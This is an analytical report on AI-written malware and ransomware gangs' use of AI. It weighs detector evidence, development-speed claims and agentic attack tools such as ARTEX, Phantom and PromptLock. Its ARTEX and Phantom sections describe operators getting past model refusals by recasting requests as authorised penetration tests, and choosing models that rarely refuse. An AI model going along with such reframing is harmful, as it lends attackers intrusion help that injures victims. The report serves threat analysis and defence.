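In *MASCOT-Android*, Li, S and colleagues (2026) collected source code for 1,093 pieces of Android malware, dating from January 2011 to January 2025, from the code-sharing site GitHub and reviewed each one by hand. They then ran two AI detectors on the code: GPTZero, made mainly for ordinary text, and GPTSniffer, made for code.

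Li and colleagues show the results for the Java specimens as a coloured network, in which links mark reused code, but don't publish the percentage flagged each year. The number of flagged specimens began to rise in 2017–18, and they formed denser clusters after 2022. Strong signals were rare and moderate ones common, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that AI mostly helped to improve malware rather than write it from scratch.

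Li and colleagues link the early rise to milestones such as the first GPT model in 2018, but that model could not have written a working Android app. The flags from those years are almost certainly false alarms, and they acknowledge false alarms before 2018. Whatever caused these false alarms could have caused more in later years. Moderate scores might also reflect uncertain detection rather than partly AI-written malware.

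The detectors gave conflicting results for a 2024 file in a program that texts back a phone's location. GPTSniffer gave a 99.9% probability that AI had written it, while GPTZero classified it as mainly human-written but marked 13 possible traces of AI. Code reuse also complicates the count, because one flagged file can appear in several later programs without anyone using AI again. Li and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about any single sample.

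Yearly rates would allow a rough correction for false alarms. If a detector flags a share $r$ of recent malware, wrongly flags a share $f$ of human malware and catches a share $t$ of AI malware, the true AI share is

$$a = \frac{r-f}{t-f}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector flagged 35% of recent malware samples and 20% of those from before AI could write code, and that it caught 80% of AI-written malware. After correcting for false positives and missed cases, the true share of AI-written malware among the recent samples would be 25%. This correction assumes that human malware authors haven't changed their style, which is hard to check.

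### Judging one PowerShell script

AICD Bench's nine languages don't include PowerShell, and the benchmark doesn't test malware as a separate kind of program. Slopoly's language and purpose would therefore both be new to its detectors, which averaged 0.21 in such cases.

X-Force's analysts read the script themselves and mention no detector, so that score doesn't measure their accuracy. Because they know how criminals usually write code, they may do better than software trained on puzzle solutions. But they may rarely learn whether they were right, since few criminals confirm how they wrote their code. X-Force publishes no error rate, so nobody outside the team can tell how often its "likely" AI-generated label is correct.

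Running a detector on Slopoly now wouldn't settle whether AI wrote it. Outsiders have only the edited copy, and the missing parts might have affected the result. The builder may also have inserted random function names, and Orel and colleagues found naming patterns to be an important clue. A short script also gives a detector less evidence. When Chauhan and Nur cut their samples from 512 tokens to 64, the score on familiar code fell from 0.993 to 0.946.

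### What a proper test would need

A proper test would start with PowerShell malware of known origin. The human scripts should date from before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and researchers should generate the AI scripts themselves. Relying on programmers' comments about when they used AI is less accurate. Mao and colleagues checked 100 functions they had labelled as AI-generated from such comments, and 87 of the labels were correct. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) is a good starting point because it pairs real PowerShell malware with versions written by LLMs.

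The human and AI scripts should do the same jobs. Otherwise, analysts might just learn that one type of malware in the test is usually AI-written. The set should also include old human scripts that a chatbot has tidied and AI scripts without comments, to test whether analysts can recognise AI authorship or only neat, commented code.

Analysts from several companies should then judge whether each script is AI-generated, without knowing its origin, and say how likely they think it is. Researchers could count the false alarms and misses, and check whether about three-quarters of the scripts rated 75% likely to be AI-generated actually were. The results would apply only to scripts, since X-Force expects compiled malware to be harder to judge.

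The test would need hundreds of human-written scripts. If analysts judged 100 of them without a false alarm, their true false-alarm rate could still be 3%, because at that rate they would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1%, they would need to judge about 300 without a false alarm.

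## How much AI speeds up malware writing

Nobody measured how long Slopoly took to write, so IBM X-Force's phrase "a fraction of the time" is an inference from the falling cost of software in general. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much time AI saves.

The client was only one part of the framework, so it's unclear what to time. If an LLM wrote the client in ten minutes and a person spent two weeks on the server, AI would have saved little of the total time. Better evidence on speed has to come from other malware and ordinary programming.

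### Small models can imitate real PowerShell malware

The experiment closest to the Slopoly case is in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, a paper published in June 2026. Luciano Pianese and three colleagues had LLMs recreate malicious PowerShell from written descriptions. Of the 1,944 samples in their dataset, only 817 are complete scripts, none much longer than 250 lines. The other 1,127 are single-line commands, mostly from tools that companies use to test their own defences.

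The researchers tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without going through an AI company. All were small by current standards, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). The standard versions weren't accurate enough at PowerShell to produce working malware, so the researchers trained them further and tested them on samples that were not in the training data.

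They ran each generated sample and its original in identical virtual machines, with the security software turned off, and recorded which detection rules each one triggered. A rule of this kind recognises one suspicious action, such as arranging for a program to restart after a reboot. To compare the two lists, the researchers used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of rules that both samples triggered by the number that at least one of them triggered:

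$$J = \frac{|G \cap T|}{|G \cup T|}$$

$G$ is the set of rules the generated sample triggers, and $T$ is the set the original triggers. Suppose the original triggers five rules, and the generated version triggers four of those and one other. They share four of six rules in total, so $J = 4/6$, or 67%. Identical sets score 100%.

The best model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had a median score of 84.5%, and 48.4% of its samples triggered exactly the same rules as the originals. The other three matched exactly for 31% to 47% of samples. When the researchers compressed the DeepSeek model to run on weaker hardware, its exact matches fell to 35.9%. These figures cover the 212 test samples whose originals triggered at least one rule.

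The scores may overstate the models' ability. Nearly half of the full test set consisted of single-line commands, which are probably easier to match than a whole backdoor, and the headline figures combine them with the rest of the set. Triggering the same rules also doesn't prove that the malware works. A copy of Slopoly that sent its results to the wrong address could score 100% and still be useless to an attacker.

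The models also had a lot of help from the descriptions, which listed the operations step by step and named the parts of Windows involved because analysts had written them by studying the finished malware. An attacker who can write such a description already knows how the malware should work, and a novice usually doesn't. Pianese and colleagues measured how faithfully a model can carry out a detailed design. They didn't time human programmers or test whether beginners could get the same results, so their study provides only part of the evidence needed to support X-Force's claim.

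Their results make it more plausible that a weak model wrote Slopoly, since even a small model running on an attacker's own machine can apparently produce a usable script. But the attackers might have needed to train the model first, which also takes time and skill.

### VoidLink: 88,000 lines in about a week

The evidence on timing is much better for VoidLink, a malware framework for hidden, long-term access to Linux servers, especially in the cloud. Its developer left a server directory open to the internet. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the directory exposed source code, work plans and files that the AI coding assistant TRAE SOLO had saved automatically.

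The earliest plan for VoidLink is dated November 27, 2025. A test record from December 4 shows that the malware already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. That is about 12,600 lines a day, or nearly nine a minute around the clock. No one could type that fast for a week, so the developer must have used AI, existing code or both. Check Point found signs of both, and thinks the developer gave the model a small existing codebase, which it then rewrote completely. Check Point concludes that one person probably went from concept to working malware in less than a week.

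The plans scheduled the work over 20 weeks for three teams, and the whole project over 30. Finishing in one week would make the developer 20 to 30 times as fast as planned. But an AI model wrote the plans, so the schedule is only a model's guess at how long people would need. Such guesses vary from model to model. The research group Epoch AI had three leading models estimate how long an engineer would need, without AI, to make changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For the typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. VoidLink also wasn't finished on December 4. It worked by then, but Check Point watched the developer add more components afterwards.

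The starting date is also in doubt. Cisco Talos knows of VoidLink victims from September 2025, two months before the earliest plan. It thinks those attacks used version 1.0 and that the leaked documents describe version 2.0. If so, the reported week was the time someone took to rebuild a program they already had. Check Point told The Hacker News that it had seen no evidence of VoidLink in use that September and could not verify activity outside its own data.

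Talos puts the development time at about two months, which it says a small team would struggle to match without AI. That is roughly two to three and a half times as fast as a schedule of 20 to 30 weeks. Depending on which start date and schedule are correct, AI made VoidLink's developer between two and 30 times as fast.

Check Point also gave the recovered specifications to the same coding tool, and the model produced code that resembled VoidLink's. Check Point calls this quick but gives no times. As in the PowerShell experiment, the model started from an existing, detailed design.

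### A skilled developer and a careless one

VoidLink's developer managed the AI much as a lead engineer manages a team, setting coding rules and dividing the work into stages, with tests for each. The finished code follows the rules so closely that Check Point considers the link between the two beyond doubt. Check Point Research (2026) wrote in a later digest that it had first thought VoidLink took several people months to build.

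Whoever made Slopoly apparently took much less care. They could be a novice, or an expert who quickly wrote a script that only had to work once. The same digest describes most criminals who discuss AI on forums as unsophisticated users with no structured way of working, and says more capable developers leave far fewer traces there. Slopoly looks more like the forum users' work, but a single script is weak evidence of its maker's skill.

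VoidLink therefore isn't a good guide to how much time Slopoly's developer saved, because AI can save more time on a big project and a skilled developer can use it more effectively. If a competent programmer would need two days to write a backdoor like Slopoly, AI can't save more than two days.

### Measurements of ordinary programmers

Researchers have measured AI's effect on ordinary programming much more often than on malware development, and their results for ordinary programming vary widely. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reviews the early studies. In a laboratory test, programmers with an AI assistant finished a small, self-contained JavaScript task 55.8% faster. In three company experiments covering 4,867 developers, those with AI completed 26% more tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source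 developers working on their own projects. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to make them 20% to 24% faster.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, using AI tools that were probably close to what Hive0163 could have had when it deployed Slopoly. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR randomly chose whether developers could use AI on each task. With AI, the ten developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

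The true effect was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most makes the average saving look smaller. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from joining. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report their time. Becker and colleagues call the result very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up and are redesigning the experiment.

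Programmers' estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the participants in the first trial had been.

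Company data depends less on what people believe about themselves. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers studied between January and April 2026. It estimates that engineers who started using coding agents such as Claude Code got about 24% more code changes accepted than they would have otherwise. Microsoft's engineers already had older AI tools, so this is the gain from newer tools over older ones. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and an accepted change can be large or trivial.

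The speedup also depends on the kind of work. In a small industrial trial reported in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers with an AI agent took at least as long as those without one on every first-day task. On one 30-minute task, both agent users ran out of time, while the two developers working by hand finished in 14 and 26 minutes.

Slopoly is closer to the task in the JavaScript test than to those in METR's trials. It is a small new program that does well-known things, whereas METR's first participants were changing large projects they knew very well. A large saving on the script itself is therefore believable, even if experienced open-source developers save only 18% of their time. By "a fraction", X-Force presumably meant a much larger saving than that.

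### The cost of checking

Checking AI-written code takes up part of the time saved in writing it. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one organisation's use of coding agents, 18% of respondents mentioned the time needed to verify the output, which sometimes exceeded the time saved. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed work records from 718 companies and found that code review had become a bottleneck. After companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

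A criminal can skip much of this. Nobody has to approve a backdoor before it goes onto a victim's server. If it crashes there, that matters to the attackers only if they have no other way in, and Hive0163 had at least two others. So attackers may keep more of the time AI saves than a software company can, as long as they tolerate bad code.

Attackers who use AI to write malware faster may understand the code less well, which could be a problem when they need to change it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of 59 computer science students, coding agents made the first version of a program more accurate but left the students understanding it less well. The agents didn't help when the students had to extend the program. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) also found lower comprehension in a randomised trial with 52 developers, except among those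 who used the AI for explanations rather than having it do the work. This matters much more for a tool like NodeSnake, which Hive0163's developers improved over many months, than for a script that the attackers use once and throw away.

### More code, but not as many more programs

Counting lines of code, as was done for VoidLink, makes AI look more productive than other measures do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three generations of AI tools. With all three, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before. They recorded 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but published only 1.3 times as many releases (versions ready for others to use).

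Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a "weak-link" model, in which the slowest human step limits the whole process, so making one step much faster achieves little unless the others speed up too. They also found more new apps in four app stores, but no increase in their total use. The same could happen with malware, since a gang with twice as many backdoors still needs networks to install them in.

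Anthropic's figures show a similar gap. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates from this that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. That increase is much less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate.

### How much of an attack is coding?

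X-Force also makes a broader claim, that AI-generated malware helps attackers by "reducing the time an operator needs to develop and execute an attack". Faster coding reduces the total only in proportion to how much of the work is coding. If coding takes up a share $p$ of the attackers' working hours, and AI makes it $s$ times as fast, the whole job takes this share of the former time:

$$(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}$$

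Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack takes 200 hours of work, with 20 spent writing code and the rest spent getting in, exploring the network, stealing files and negotiating. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the coding takes 2 hours and the whole attack takes 182, a saving of 9%. Even if the coding took no time, the attack would still take 180 hours.

The table shows the total hours under other assumptions. The first speed is based on the time saved by returning developers in METR's second trial, and the second is the median claimed by respondents to METR's survey.

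| Hours of coding, out of 200 | 18% less coding time | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 198 | 193 | 191 |
| 20 | 196 | 187 | 182 |
| 100 | 182 | 133 | 110 |

The share of an attack's hours spent on coding matters at least as much as the speed-up. A tenfold gain on 10 hours of coding saves less time than an 18% gain on 100 hours. Nobody has published that share for Hive0163, but the Slopoly intrusion relied mostly on existing tools. According to Talos, the group using VoidLink doesn't seem to have used AI for the break-ins themselves, so faster coding would not have shortened that work. Attackers who let AI do the other steps could save much more time, but that is a separate use from writing malware.

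When a gang reuses its malware, coding makes up an even smaller share of the work in each attack. Suppose a backdoor takes 40 hours to write and a gang uses it against 80 victims, about the number Interlock claimed in 2025. The coding then takes 30 minutes per victim. If AI cut the 40 hours to 4, the gang would save 27 minutes per attack.

If the gang instead writes a new backdoor for every victim, as X-Force expects, 80 backdoors would take 3,200 hours by hand, which few gangs would consider worthwhile. With AI they would take 320. But the gang used to spend only 40 hours writing one backdoor that it reused, so it would now spend eight times as long on coding. It might still do so if new code were harder to detect or trace.

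Something similar happens in legitimate software. Respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* often used coding agents for work outside their usual tasks or for things they would otherwise have put off. Only one of 44 said the work would have happened anyway, just more slowly. Epoch AI treats its estimates of unaided effort as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

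Slopoly may also be malware that Hive0163 would not have written without an LLM, since the group already had NodeSnake, InterlockRAT and Supper and might have used one of those instead. If so, an LLM could have made Slopoly in a fraction of the time it would take by hand and still have added a few hours to the group's work.

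## What other attacks show about ransomware groups and AI

Mühr predicts that criminals could soon be using mostly AI-generated malware and that agentic attacks will follow. By early December 2026, agentic attacks were common enough that the FBI had issued two warnings about them, but ransomware gangs were behind few of the published cases. The prediction about malware is harder to test, because analysts can rarely tell from a finished program whether its author used AI.

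### Faster theft in 750 incidents

Testing a forecast about criminals in general requires evidence from more than one intrusion, such as a security company's records for a whole year. Unit 42 (2026) responded to more than 750 major incidents in more than 50 countries in 2025. It calls AI a "force multiplier" for attackers. The one measurement it offers in support is that data theft in the fastest attacks became four times as fast.

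That figure measures only speed. To credit AI with the change, investigators would have to compare attacks that used it with similar attacks that didn't, and they often can't tell which attacks used it. Unit 42 also describes changes that could have sped up theft without AI. Weaknesses in how organisations manage logins played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations, and attackers increasingly signed in with stolen credentials. Someone who signs in to a cloud service as an employee may reach the files at once, without having to explore a network.

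A change in the mix of attacks could account for the whole increase in speed. In Unit 42's extortion cases, the share of attackers who only stole data rose from under 10% in earlier years to 22% in 2025. Suppose these attackers need one hour to get the data and all others need four (both times are invented). If 10 of 100 attacks take one hour in the first year, the fastest 25 include 15 four-hour attacks, and their median is four hours. If 22 attacks take one hour the next year, the median of the fastest 25 drops to one hour, which makes them four times as fast even though no attacker has become faster.

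AI probably saved some attackers time, since Unit 42 describes criminals using it to write code, produce text and research targets. But nobody has shown how much of the fourfold change came from AI. The sample is also skewed towards serious cases, because Unit 42 got involved only after the victim's own security team called for help.

Preventable gaps, such as security controls that covered only part of a network, helped the attackers in more than 90% of the breaches. A mediocre backdoor like Slopoly may be good enough against organisations with such gaps. Gangs' existing malware was also good enough, so they have less reason to replace it.

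### Unit 42's follow-up

Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, an undated follow-up to the February report, is more sceptical. In it, threat intelligence director Andy Piazza says the company "has not observed a meaningful shift in capabilities" from AI. He thinks media coverage makes AI-enabled campaigns look more common than they are, partly because the market wants to hear about AI's impact. Attackers are testing malware written with AI and malware that calls a model, but he says these campaigns have not yet had major effects.

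Piazza's colleague Richard Emerson agrees that AI has not created new ways to break in, but puts more weight on the speed and scale it allows. He describes an extortion operation in which an AI agent worked on every stage, though not fully autonomously. The agent made the operation simpler and faster. The follow-up doesn't name the gang or the victim, or say how much time the agent saved, so outsiders can't judge how much the humans still did.

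These views conflict with X-Force's less than they seem to. Mühr also expects the early effect to be a "numbers game" rather than more sophisticated attacks, and an attacker can get much faster without learning anything new. Piazza's assessment does contradict Mühr's phrase "fundamental shift", at least for the period the assessment covers. Piazza warns that the assessment could change as more attackers adopt AI. If it dates from before August 2026, it also predates the wave of attacks with a tool called ARTEX.

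### PromptLock, PROMPTFLUX and PromptSpy

X-Force names three AI-integrated programs as signs of what may come next.

| Program | What the model does | Status when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| PromptLock | Writes scripts that find, steal and encrypt files, and drafts the ransom note | University prototype |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the program's code to help it avoid detection | Experimental, still in development |
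| PromptSpy | Works out how to keep the malicious app open on a particular Android phone | Possibly a prototype, with no infections in its discoverer's data |

Of the three, only PromptLock is ransomware. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware, and researchers at New York University then identified it as their own prototype. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Like PROMPTSTEAL, it carries instructions in ordinary language, and an AI model writes new scripts to suit each victim's computer. The prototype showed that this design is possible, but not that any gang had adopted it.

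In the 2025 threat report that also described PROMPTSTEAL, Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. ESET, which disclosed the PromptSpy app in February 2026, found a website apparently meant to distribute it, so the developers may have intended to use the app on real people.

PROMPTSTEAL reached real victims, but Russian state hackers used it for spying in Ukraine. None of these four programs is an example of a ransomware gang using AI-integrated malware on a victim. Gangs may also have little need for such malware, because an ordinary script can search for files and encrypt them without an AI account that someone might close.

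Relying on an AI model can also expose an attacker. Raz and colleagues put hidden identifiers in decoy documents so that an AI service could recognise a stolen file before passing it to the model. In their simulation, this stopped a PromptLock-style attack before it encrypted anything. The defence needs the AI company's cooperation and would not work against criminals who run a model on their own machines.

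### What AI companies see on their own services

An AI company can read its users' requests, so it doesn't have to guess from the style of the code whether criminals used AI. Its misuse reports are therefore better evidence of AI use than X-Force's analysis of Slopoly or Unit 42's of the tidy scripts from a ransomware case it investigated.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to help write ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it. The same report described a seller who had used Claude to build ransomware and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. According to Anthropic, the seller seemed unable to write the difficult parts without AI. The seller's case fits the worry about novices much better than Hive0163 does.

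OpenAI was more reserved in October 2025, reporting that attackers were adding its models to familiar methods to work faster but were not gaining new offensive abilities from them. Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly reported that in the last three months of 2025, attackers became more productive with AI at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. Slopoly appeared just after this period, so an LLM-written backdoor would not have been unusual.

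By September 2026, Google was describing attacks that relied much more on AI. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a financially motivated attacker who hacked an organisation's cloud systems and ran a team of AI agents from there. The campaign hit many targets and took six hours. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, expects criminals to prefer attacks that are too fast for defenders to respond to.

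Hultquist also said, "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That is a reasonable working assumption for a defender, but it doesn't measure how many groups use AI. Google sees what people do with its own models and what its investigators find elsewhere, which leaves out a gang that quietly runs an open-weight model. Google also disabled accounts behind several of the campaigns in its September report, according to SecurityBrief US. Such shutdowns give criminals who want to keep their tools a reason to stay off AI companies' services, and the longer they do, the less representative the companies' reports become.

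### ARTEX and the warnings of November 2026

ARTEX is an open-source tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a company's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. A Chinese security engineer released it in July 2026. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects one. Attackers have mostly chosen cheap DeepSeek models, which rarely refuse a request described as penetration testing, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

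In that alert, issued on November 13, the FBI said that malicious use had begun by August and that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Criminals using ARTEX took personal information on about 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean financial institutions. The developer removed the tool from GitHub on October 8 after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version remain available.

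ARTEX seems to have spread faster after its takedown. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed to the internet between June 1 and November 24, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the takedown. Some of the pages belong to researchers and legitimate testers, not criminals.

Google's warnings also grew stronger over the autumn. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), from October 30, recalled that in September the most advanced attackers were only beginning to adopt agentic methods. On November 16, Google announced that attackers' use of AI had reached a "critical inflection point" (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*). One of the campaigns behind that warning used a similar tool called Cairn against aerospace organisations. The security company CrowdStrike linked a group it calls Vapor Panda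 to an October campaign that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations.

Most of the named ARTEX users are not ransomware gangs. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups, five with names or histories that link them to China or North Korea. The sixth, Storm-3358, is after money. It began using ARTEX against the financial sector in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). Jones's *Financially motivated threat cluster uses AI-enabled tools against banking sector* (2026) adds that the group works from Cambodia and combines ARTEX with conventional hacking tools.

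Criminals have also found ways to avoid paying for AI models. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an Amazon investigation of groups that used ARTEX to steal login keys for AI services. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys.

### How alarming is this?

There are good reasons for alarm. A free tool went from release to attacks in many industries within about four months. The FBI says it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once, and lets small groups run more campaigns at the same time. ARTEX is noisy and may set off alarms, but a security team that needs half a day to react will be too late to stop a three-hour intrusion. If model prices fall and agents improve, attackers can cheaply retry targets that escaped the first time.

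Ransomware gangs could benefit from such a tool without using it themselves. Many buy access from brokers, who find neglected systems and break into them, and ARTEX is strongest at that work. If brokers can get into more networks, the gangs will have more victims to choose from. An investigator would then find a human-run ransomware attack, with perhaps no trace of the agent that broke in weeks earlier. Nobody has documented this chain of events, but attackers have already carried out each step separately.

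Many of the same documents also support the sceptical reading. Microsoft says the six groups used ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing. According to ThreatRoundup, the FBI's second notice, on December 5, describes people still choosing the targets and supervising the agents, and it doesn't name victims or give the number of incidents. In at least one case in the November alert, security software on individual computers blocked the agents' attempts to reach the servers that manage a network's logins. Switzerland's cybersecurity centre had confirmed only five attacks involving AI agents.

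Some of the large numbers are also less reliable than they look. In its original alert, the FBI said that an attack on customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company, "enabled access to" more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. The text in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only attempted sign-ins to those accounts. An agent can try thousands of accounts quickly, so counting attempts makes its attacks look more successful than they were.

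The alarmed reading seems right about the rapid growth of agentic attacks in late 2026, and Mühr deserves credit for expecting it in March. On ransomware, the sceptical reading is better supported, because most of the evidence about ARTEX concerns getting into networks. To get paid, a gang must also reach valuable data, get past the defences inside the network and put enough pressure on the victim.

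### Why leading gangs mostly stayed away

BushidoToken, a threat researcher who tracks ransomware daily, points out in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (2026) that the leading ransomware crews are largely missing from these reports, and names the affiliates of Akira, Qilin and Rhysida as examples. Affiliates are criminals who carry out attacks with a gang's rented ransomware and keep most of the ransom. Rhysida is relevant here because it is Interlock's closest known relative.

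BushidoToken's main explanation is that agents are too noisy and erratic. Leading affiliates attack large companies with security teams on duty around the clock, where one clumsy step can end an intrusion that might have earned millions. These affiliates also already have methods that work. The FBI's description of ARTEX's traffic supports the claim that agents are noisy, although an attacker who finishes in three hours may not care.

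ARTEX and its competitors are best at finding and breaking into internet-facing systems, but leading affiliates usually buy access from brokers instead. These affiliates are skilled at the later stages of an attack, such as moving through a Windows network and encrypting the servers that run virtual machines. BushidoToken thinks current agents add little to that work.

This argument applies less well to Hive0163. Interlock doesn't rent out its ransomware, and although it uses outside suppliers to reach victims, it sometimes breaks in itself, as it did with the Cisco flaw. An agent that searches for neglected systems could save it more work than it would save an affiliate who buys access. Even so, BushidoToken doesn't list Interlock among the cases of AI use.

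Secrecy is another obstacle. A commercial AI service may log every command, suspend the account or hand the records to the police. A gang can avoid this by running a capable model itself, but that takes maintenance staff and expensive chips, which export controls make hard to get in Russia. BushidoToken adds that bills grow quickly because agents keep retrying, which uses a lot of model output.

Cost seems the weakest of these reasons, judging by the gangs that did pay.

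### The exceptions, and what they paid

BushidoToken knows of two cases involving established ransomware operations, both uncovered by the security company SOCRadar. In one, an affiliate of INC and the related Lynx ransomware used a tool called CyberStrikeAI to attack unpatched firewalls. The affiliate spent about $4,500 on OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' AI models. The affiliate reportedly also used the tool on Windows login systems and virtual-machine servers after getting inside, though BushidoToken expects agents to be of little use at that stage.

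The other case cost about $23,900. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) attributes it to affiliates of those two gangs, who ran intrusions through a framework called Phantom. According to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026), a human wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, while commercial AI models carried out the intrusion. When a model refused, the operator rewrote the request as an authorised security test, the same excuse that Talos found in other attackers' logs.

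Check Point ranked The Gentlemen second in 2026 by number of published victims, according to *Who Runs the Ransomware Group ‘The Gentlemen?’* (Krebs, 2026). The gang started in mid-2025, although BushidoToken calls it long-running. Affiliates can work for several gangs, so one affiliate's use of AI doesn't show that the whole gang has adopted it.

SOCRadar found records of 8,257 messages in 133 sessions, and an estimated 62 organisations among the targets. If the $23,900 covers the same activity, the models cost about $385 per target. The Gentlemen's affiliates keep 90% of each ransom. At the median payment of $150,000 that Coveware reported for the second quarter of 2026, the share of targets that would have to pay to cover the model bill is

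$$\frac{385}{0.9 \times 150{,}000} \approx 0.0029$$

or about one in 350. The calculation leaves out servers, purchased access and the operators' time, and Coveware's clients may differ from these victims. But the bill would have to be many times larger before it discouraged a gang that collects payments of this size. Attackers with stolen AI accounts, like those Amazon investigated, pay nothing at all.

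Phantom had mixed results against companies' endpoint protection, according to its operators' own logs. SOCRadar concluded that reused passwords extended the attackers' reach more than anything else. In one case, a single password opened the victim's remote-access gateway, servers, backups and security software. A human intruder could have used that password just as well, but perhaps could not have attacked as many organisations at once.

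Baciu describes a further exception, the attack on British schools by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware gang. The evidence that AI took part is the timing of the attacker's commands. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. Starting a new task took minutes. A person typing would normally need longer for a complete rewrite, so Baciu suspects that a human chose the tasks and a model handled the retries.

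Bitdefender never saw the model, and Baciu acknowledges that a person might have been copying commands from a chatbot and pasting the results back. Timing has one advantage over tidy code comments as evidence, because it comes from what happened during the attack. But it covers only nine retries, and a skilled person with prepared alternatives could also switch quickly.

Smaller gangs experiment more openly. BushidoToken mentions WhiteArmor, which ran ARTEX from a server that researchers could tie to the gang's website, and n0n, which spent more than $7,000 on AI models. Newer gangs have less to lose from a failed experiment and fewer good tools of their own. They are also more careless, which makes them easier to catch.

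### What investigators can't see

The public evidence on ransomware and AI depends largely on which uses leave traces. An agent that sends thousands of requests to a company's website shows up in the company's logs, but a criminal who asks a private model to write a script, disguise code or summarise stolen documents leaves almost nothing for the victim to find. BushidoToken thinks leading affiliates probably use AI this way, and that outsiders will learn of it only when someone makes a mistake.

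Published cases could give a misleading picture of how ransomware gangs use AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 gangs privately use AI for coding and investigators find out about 4% of them, while 5 gangs use AI agents and investigators find out about 60%. The public record would then include two gangs that use AI for coding and three that use agents. Agents would look more common, even though ten times as many gangs use AI for coding.

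A private coding model is also much easier to set up than a private team of agents. The models that Pianese and colleagues trained to write PowerShell malware were small enough to run on modest hardware. A gang could therefore get scripts like Slopoly without the secrecy and cost problems that BushidoToken describes.

X-Force's forecast about criminal arsenals is almost impossible to refute at present because private coding help leaves so little trace. Investigators would see about what they see today whether gangs wrote most of their malware with LLMs and then cleaned up or compiled the code, or most gangs still wrote it by hand. The scarcity of reports of AI-generated ransomware tools is therefore weak evidence against the forecast, and BushidoToken's belief in widespread private use is a plausible guess.

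Criminal forums provide separate evidence, since people there discuss tools before anyone uses them on a victim. Sophos looked at several in early 2025 and found that most users were still unenthusiastic about generative AI, though some used it for routine tasks. That was before coding agents were in wide use. Forum evidence is also incomplete because, as Check Point noted in its 2026 digest, more capable developers leave few traces there.

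Criminals' exposed servers may be a better sample, provided that investigators found them for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, AWS found Interlock's own server while investigating the Cisco flaw, and its report doesn't mention AI. At the moment, reports on such servers usually mention AI only when investigators find traces of it. If investigators recorded whether each server held prompts, model settings or AI bills, and published the result even when they found none, the share with AI traces would give a rough minimum for the share of gangs that use AI.

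## Whether cheap malware will weaken attribution and detection

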